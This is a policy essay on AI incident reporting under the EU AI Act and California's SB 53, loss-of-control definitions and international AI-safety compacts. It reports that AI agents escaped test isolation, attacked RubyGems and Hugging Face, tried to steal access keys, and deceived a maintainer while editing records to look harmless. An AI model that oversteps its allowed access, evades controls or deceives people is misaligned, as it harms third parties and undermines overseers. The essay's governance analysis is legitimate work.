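Hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems on 11 May. Ruby Central, which runs the site, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed the packages to OpenAI's internal agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). They found that the agents had run their own code on a related documentation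 site and tried to steal users' access keys. They could not tell whether any theft had succeeded.

OpenAI confirmed its agents' role but told the news agency AFP that they had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks". *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this reply. The tasks could have been harmless even if the agents attacked the site, since an agent can choose a harmful way of doing a harmless task.

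### Where the EU's definition of "serious incident" came from

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to at least one of four kinds of harm.

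The OECD published its own definitions in May 2024. It calls an event that leads to harm an "AI incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD's definition of an incident alongside the EU's. The OECD's definition lists the same four kinds of harm as the EU's, in the same order, but mostly doesn't require them to be serious.

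| Element | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, Article 3(49), 2024 | OECD "AI incident", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | "leads, might have led or might lead" | "leads" | "leads" |
| People | death or serious damage to health | death or serious harm to health | any injury or harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | serious and irreversible disruption of its "management and operation" | the same, but "management or operation" | any disruption of its "management and operation" |
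| Rights | not mentioned | infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights |
| Property and environment | serious damage | serious harm | any harm, including to communities |

The EU's wording is older than the OECD's. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" death or other grave consequences. The Commission reused this wording in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act and added critical infrastructure. In December 2022 the Council of the EU deleted "might have led or might lead" and sorted the harms into the current four groups.

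The OECD's paper followed seventeen months later. It uses the phrase "management and operation", as the EU's drafts do, while the final Act has "management or operation". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 the OECD also surveyed how regulations and databases define AI incidents. The OECD therefore very probably worked from an EU draft, although no drafting record confirms this.

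The EU's definition covered near misses, events that almost caused harm, until the Council removed them. The OECD's separate term "hazard" fits many of them, but neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 attaches a reporting duty to that term. The AISI test would have been much easier to fit under the 2021 definition, because malicious code in a public project might well have led to serious harm.

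### The argument for a purposive reading

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the EU's reporting duty depends on a definition that fits general-purpose models badly. Legislators defined "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, they added rules for general-purpose models but kept the same definition.

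LawAI's main example is a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The only listed harm that plausibly fits is serious harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the incident, though it did inform the AI Office.

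LawAI proposes interpreting the definition in light of its purpose, which is to let the regulator know when a systemic risk is becoming real. The Commission has already moved in this direction by counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents in its guidelines, with "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as one example. LawAI infers from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to report these cybersecurity breaches if their model directly or indirectly led to them. EU courts routinely consider a provision's aims and context, which supports LawAI's approach in general.

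The inference from the word "self" is weaker than the rest of the argument. A model that copies out its own parameters breaches its developer's security, so the example doesn't show that attacks on other organisations count. The code's wording supports LawAI's argument better, because it covers a breach that the model led to and doesn't specify whose security must be breached. But the code is voluntary, and the guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, so a court might hesitate to hold the provider to a duty it could not have found in the Act itself.

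### Applying the two laws

The EU duty and California's reporting clause both depend on whether the law covers the model, whether a listed harm or event occurred, whether the model caused it, and who must report.

| Question | AISI test, EU | AISI test, California | RubyGems, EU | RubyGems, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model? | probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, unclear for Mythos 5 | depends on training computation | doubtful if used only internally | depends on training computation |
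| Listed harm or event? | no | no | not clearly in the Act, arguable under the guidelines | none on the known facts |
| Causal link? | no harm to link | no listed event to link | yes, for the disruption | no listed event to link |
| Who must report? | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In the AISI test, the EU duty applies only if the model was on the EU market. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, so that model probably qualifies. AISI notes that the tested configurations were not commercially available, but Anthropic may still have offered Mythos 5 in Europe in another form. The missing filters probably don't affect whether the duty applies, because the Act itself requires providers to test their models adversarially.

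Showing harm is a larger obstacle. The malicious code never entered the project, nobody was injured, and no infrastructure failed. A lawyer could argue, though it seems a stretch, that an agent infringes EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, by researching real maintainers and then deceiving them. Gomez and colleagues also note that a company can hardly use this category of harm as a trigger until someone has listed all the relevant obligations and worked out what an infringement of each would look like in the company's data. The Commission's guidelines may not help either, because a failed attack may not be a breach.

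Even if the event qualified, AISI would have no duty to report it, because Article 55 applies only to providers. AISI had the logs, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have depended on what it told them.

In California, outsiders often cannot confirm whether a model is above SB 53's computing threshold. Of the four reportable events, only deception of the developer requires neither physical harm nor very large damage. In the AISI test, an agent deceived a maintainer and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. But its known targets were outsiders, not Anthropic. If it had deceived Anthropic, the exception for tests might not have applied, because AISI was testing for hacking skill, not deception.

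The RubyGems case is harder under EU law. OpenAI was using the agents internally, and a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act. Some authors argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, so the result could depend on whether OpenAI intended that model for the EU market. The causal link is easy to establish, since the agents uploaded the packages themselves.

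The site's four-day suspension of new registrations was a disruption, but it was reversible, and a code library is probably not critical infrastructure. Stolen access keys might indicate a breach of data protection duties and so fall under the category on fundamental rights, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the agents obtained any. Running code on someone else's servers could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's broader reading. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

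California's clause would probably not cover RubyGems either, because the known harm was not physical and was far below $1 billion. Kitts and colleagues also report that agents used RubyGems packages while hacking OpenAI's infrastructure. If those agents deceived OpenAI to get past its monitoring, the clause on deception might apply. OpenAI would still have to decide that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI thinks no developer can make that judgement with confidence.

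Regulators can sometimes request information without waiting for a report, but only about incidents they know of. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office already knew about those incidents, but nobody had publicly connected OpenAI with the RubyGems attack until outside researchers examined the packages.

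### Whether either event was a loss of control

The AISI test probably doesn't meet the definition in the EU's code, which requires people to have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. The agents acted outside the intended scope, which might suggest that AISI could not reliably direct them. But AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, so the test doesn't show that they would have ignored such an instruction.

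The RubyGems incident is a closer case. OpenAI's agents tried to steal keys while doing tasks that OpenAI calls harmless, and Kitts and colleagues found that agents were still using the site in June. This is some evidence that OpenAI could not reliably direct them. But if OpenAI hadn't noticed what they were doing, it may still have been able to stop them. An earlier draft of the code, which called the risk "loss of human oversight", would have fitted that situation better. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest of the three, because the agents got around controls that OpenAI had built to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

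Classifying an event as a loss of control wouldn't by itself create a duty to report it in the EU. Article 3(49) determines which incidents a provider must report, and that article doesn't mention control. The code's definition is used to determine which risks a signatory must assess. LawAI wants the reporting duty to cover losses of control and argues that, on a purposive reading, it might already do so.

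### The case for reporting near misses

Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no binding AI framework required companies to report near misses. All four categories in Article 3(49) require harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Most of SB 53's reportable events also require harm. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

To see what a wider rule would cover, Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases required escalation, two required an alert to other countries, and three required no response. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that could affect other systems or countries. In one such case, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents.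 They obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which an attacker could have used to cause severe harm.

Not every scare counts as a near miss under the criteria. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The other case that led to an alert involved a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The AISI test came after the study, but it looks similar enough that it would probably have led to at least an alert under the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that these results depend on their own judgement and a small sample.

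Gomez and colleagues' best argument for reporting before harm is that different organisations may see the danger and its result. A developer may notice that its model has given someone detailed help with a weapon, but any attack would happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. The police might see the attack without knowing about the model. If the law requires reports only after confirmed harm, the developer doesn't know that it has to report, and nobody else knows to ask. Gomez and colleagues would require early reports where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

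Other fields already have rules for events that stop short of a disaster. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and under banking rules near misses are used to help estimate risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now rates incident-reporting arrangements partly on whether they cover near misses.

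The RubyGems incident also supports the case, because it happened two months before the Hugging Face attack and involved agents from the same company. A report in May could have alerted the AI Office to the problem. However, the Office gained its enforcement powers only in August, and nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the second attack.

### Objections and narrower rules

A general duty could produce far more reports than officials can read. AI agents often explore their surroundings and try things that don't work, and a cautious company might report all of it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff already sort through many automated alerts. They also ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins. RubyGems was arguably both an incident, because the site suspended registrations, and a near miss, because the theft of keys may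 have failed.

Companies have reasons of their own to object. A report might help someone suing them or reveal a weakness that others could exploit. A duty to report whatever they find could also tempt them to look less carefully.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests rewarding voluntary reports of near misses with credit for good faith or protection from liability. The EU's code already provides that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework in September (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*) and has since published one. Incentives may well bring in more reports, but the companies with the most embarrassing incidents would gain the most from staying silent. LawAI also warns that a company can change its mind about how open to be.

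A short list of observable events would answer most of the objections about volume and vagueness. For the EU, LawAI suggests covering a near miss if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk, but this requires much the same judgement that LawAI criticises in SB 53's clause on deception. Its proposal for California is better. Developers would have to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any circumvention of the developer's controls and any theft of unreleased model weights, whether or not harm followed. They would also report near misses that they considered important to public safety, public health or national security.

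Under this list, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems incident without first finding out whether the agents had stolen any keys. The duty would apply even if the model had not passed 10^26 operations, because LawAI would extend it to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. It is less certain that the duty would cover the AISI test, because the most serious attack failed and was found by a tester, not the developer.

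LawAI would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Automated monitoring alone may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. AISI discovered its own incident through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the agents' actions as they ran.

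## The dispute in late 2026 over common definitions of AI dangers

After the incidents of 2026, more than two dozen national leaders called for AI to stay under human control. They have not agreed on what control means, and the United States opposes international rules on the subject. Governments, campaigners and researchers disagree about whether to attempt a common definition yet.

### The Manchester Compact

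On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it during the British presidency in 2027. The core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham set out four guardrails:

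1. AI does "what we want", and people can "tell when it is going wrong and step in"
2. developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
3. independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
4. the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The announcement doesn't define control or set a threshold. The guardrail on control combines obedience, monitoring and the ability to intervene. Monitoring and intervention resemble ISO's two conditions for controllability, that a system shows its state and carries out instructions, but the resemblance is too general to suggest that the wording came from ISO. "We" could mean the developer, the user or the public, a question that the Bletchley Declaration also left open. "Always" would cause trouble in a statute because, read strictly, it would make ordinary product faults violations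 of the principle. For example, if a coding agent deletes a database against its user's orders, the user has lost control of it for a few minutes.

AISI may fill some of these gaps. The government has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes consensus on technical standards as Britain's first task in the G20.

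Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the G20's leaders meet under the British presidency in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. In 2023, the EU had a nearly finished bill, and its negotiators reportedly waited for the OECD's new wording, but AISI will have no such advantage in Britain.

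Britain also needs the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. The G20 already has one compact on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* of 2 September 2026, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth. Later that month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Two days later, standing next to Trump, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI development that is "always under human control".

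Xi's remark shares only ordinary words with the UN Security Council speeches that Roytburg thinks it echoed "nearly word for word". Yoshua Bengio had spoken of AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister of the need to "retain human judgment and control". China's own governance framework had included preventing loss of control since 2025. When India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI in November 2025, he wanted "ultimate responsibility for decision-making" to stay with human beings, Deccan Herald reported. Responsibility differs from control, because a person can be responsible for a system that nobody is able to stop.

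The US and China may need a shared definition anyway. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank without being told to, officials would have to decide whether that counted as such an incident.

### Red lines without a fixed list

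The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international limits by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook influenced the first legal definitions of AI, and two legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Brando Benifei of the European Parliament. The proposed limits would build on and enforce existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener had already turned soft law into binding law in this way in California.

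The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It endorses no specific red lines and leaves their definition to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Its examples of uses include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which it notes the US and China have already agreed to rule out. One example of a behaviour is the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". But releasing an agent is a human act, so this example combines human conduct with a dangerous capability. A drafter would have to define both, as well as "uncontrolled".

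Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. Burnham hopes for an agreement in 2027, and on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Some of the campaign's organisers have since focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They ask governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts can verify, but don't propose a figure for it.

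They also describe the danger differently from Burnham. Their statement refers to "AI that improves itself", while Burnham warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control". If a model wrote all the code for its successor but engineers approved each training run, the statement's wording would arguably cover it, but Burnham's would not. AISI has warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the choice of wording could determine whether a limit applies to current practice or only to possible future developments.

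### Statements by leaders and companies

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) points to recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government as supporters.

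The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, cites the leaders' call, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and a G7 meeting on AI at Evian. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. But a promise to build a shutdown mechanism is more specific than a promise of human control, because a tester can try the mechanism. A law based on it would also have to specify who may order a shutdown and how quickly it must work.

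At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for a "shared understanding of emerging risks" and more openness about near misses. The OECD's 2024 definitions of incidents and hazards could help with near misses, but they classify events by harm and don't separate loss of control from other causes.

Many poorer countries have a different priority, which is building AI capacity. According to Xinhua, the Barbados summit's call to action urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If its members suspect that a definition of dangerous AI will be used to justify export controls, they may well write their own definition, much as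 Shaffer and Pollack's account of rival soft law would predict.

### Agreeing on a definition now

Some experts think governments can agree on common terms before they trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring trust. A warning is useful only if the government receiving it knows what it means. Common definitions would also help existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all refer to a "loss of control" without defining it. Companies are already developing their own working definitions, which will become harder to change. The history of the term "AI system" suggests that soft law is a good place to start, because OECD members could agree on wording that imposed no duties.

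Critics can reply that early wording is often vague and that vague wording can last. For example, the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" entered a recital of the AI Act unchanged. Agreement on words also doesn't guarantee agreement on duties, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed in November.

These are good objections to an ambitious definition of human control, but a modest definition could avoid most of the vagueness. For instance, governments could agree that a developer has lost control of a model if it is still running an hour after the developer ordered it to stop. This definition would miss a model that secretly deceives its developer, but officials in Washington and Beijing could apply it the same way.

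### Waiting for tests and thresholds

The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and people who want to wait can point out that nobody knows how to choose a better one. AISI wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. The same uncertainty helps explain why the EU's code of practice has no common tiers of risk. A premature threshold could also encourage developers to train models to pass one poor test.

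Even scientists who want red lines need them to be precise. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, asks developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, which is impossible if a line is too vague. Work can also continue while governments wait. Schwab and colleagues describe a practitioner's prediction of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared methods of assessment and market expectations that function like regulation.

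However, laws can work without exact tests. Privacy laws, for example, leave difficult cases to authorities and courts. Researchers also need to know what to test. If a law depended on whether people could shut a model down, developers would have a strong reason to build good shutdown tests. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, so a lack of reliable tests would be a reason to hold back a model rather than to do without a rule.

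In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That is a reason to prepare a text now rather than wait, because drafters in a crisis would probably copy whatever wording was available and would have little time to find its faults.

### Using computation as a substitute

Legislators can avoid some arguments about danger by regulating something they can measure. The EU, South Korea and three US states already use training computation to help decide which models or developers have extra duties. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and nobody has to interpret "control" to check it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on the development process that officials and independent auditors could verify. For example,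 a law could require a named person to approve every large training run.

The main difficulty is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally capable one could take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in 2028, which is far below the Californian and Korean thresholds and barely above the EU's. By 2029 it could take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below all three. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover many older and weaker models.

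The amount of computation used to train a model also doesn't measure whether people can stop it. Of two models trained with the same amount, one might shut down when told to while the other hides a copy of itself. Computation is therefore useful for deciding which companies have duties, but not for deciding when a company must report an incident or withdraw a model. California's law uses computation to select the companies and relies partly on the undefined phrase "loss of control" to define the incidents they must report.

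### Regulating conduct and harm

Cavello and colleagues assume that no single definition of AI is correct, and their handbook for Aspen Digital ends with the chapter "When Not to Define AI". The handbook's timeline gives one reason to leave the technology out of a definition. The OECD had to revise its definition after ChatGPT's release in 2022, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition needed no update because it depends on how a system affects decisions.

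Existing regulators can also enforce rules on conduct. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than the technology. Prohibitions in those jurisdictions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do. Using a model to rob a bank is a crime however the law defines AI. In September, Trump seemed to take an extreme version of this view when he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

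The drawback, as Schwab and colleagues put it, is that "enforcement waits on harm", which is a serious problem if the harm might be irreversible. Rules on conduct also require someone at fault. Many crimes require proof of a person's intent, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Supporters can respond by proposing duties that apply earlier, such as maintaining a working off switch or reporting every autonomous cyberattack. These duties don't require a definition of loss of control, though legislators would still have to decide which systems need an off switch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would later add a global alert system and ways to verify each other's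 commitments. The ban would be the easiest part to write because it could apply to any model.

### Four terms compared

"AI system" entered binding law much more successfully than the three safety terms. The table compares their conditions.

| Condition | AI system | Loss of control | Autonomy | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised author | Strong: the EU and Council of Europe adapted the OECD's text | Weak: the EU code and the International AI Safety Report differ | Weak: the OECD and ISO use different meanings | Weak: governments and companies publish their own lists |
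| Usable test | Partial: "infers" is disputed, but official guidelines give examples | Weak: few rules mention shutdown tests | Partial: human involvement is observable, but the bar varies | Partial: testers can try specific tasks, such as self-copying |
| Cost of the duty | Low: most AI systems have no duties under the AI Act | High: a developer may have to withdraw a model | Low in the AI Act, high in a weapons treaty | High: developers may need tests and safeguards before release |
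| Agreement among major powers | Partial: the US and EU use different versions | Weak: leaders endorse "human control" without a shared meaning | Partial: states described autonomous weapons but promised no treaty | Partial: the G7 agreed on a list of risks, not thresholds |
| Timing with live legislation | Strong: the OECD's revision preceded the EU's political agreement by a month | Mixed: US bills are pending, but G20 leaders meet in late 2027 | Weak: the AI Act has already set a low bar | Mixed: the G7 list arrived in time but reached only a recital |

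Four terms are too few to isolate one cause among five conditions. But good timing was not enough to get "dangerous capability" into the AI Act's articles, which used "high-impact capabilities" instead. The definition of "personal data" spread widely despite the expensive duties attached to it, partly because the EU limits data transfers. No government yet offers a similar incentive to adopt a definition of loss of control.

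Governments can also agree on a term while still being far from agreeing on a duty. Weeks after governments agreed on a characterization of autonomous weapons, ministers and UN officials were still asking for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Another problem with "dangerous capability" is that some dangerous abilities are also useful for defence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models against the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A definition that counted every strong hacking ability as dangerous could have restricted the model that helped Hugging Face defend itself.

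### What delays definitions and what distorts them

A definition can arrive late, or it can arrive on time with a changed meaning. The evidence for the causes varies in strength.

| Cause | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A major power rejects international rules | Delay | Documented in Trump's UN speech and reports of the weapons conference |
| A government puts an international agreement before its own bill | Delay | Documented for Britain; the effect on a definition is inferred |
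| Researchers lack reliable tests | Delay | AISI documents limits in safety techniques; the effect on a definition is inferred |
| No crisis has forced governments to act | Delay | Inferred from Chatham House's argument |
| Drafters reuse wording without knowing its assumptions | Distortion | Documented in Cavello and colleagues' interviews |
| Legislators keep a copy after the original changes | Distortion | Documented in the US act of 2020 |
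| Negotiators weaken wording to reach consensus | Distortion | Documented for the proposed weapons protocol, inferred for the Bletchley Declaration |
| Different bodies give a word different meanings | Distortion | Documented for "autonomy"; ISO's reasons are inferred |

Reducing delay can make distortion worse. If AISI's proposed standards contain only broad principles, the G20 could probably agree on them sooner, but each legislature would then have to write its own definition of control. A precise text would take longer and might lose American support, but drafters could copy it without having to guess what the G20 meant.
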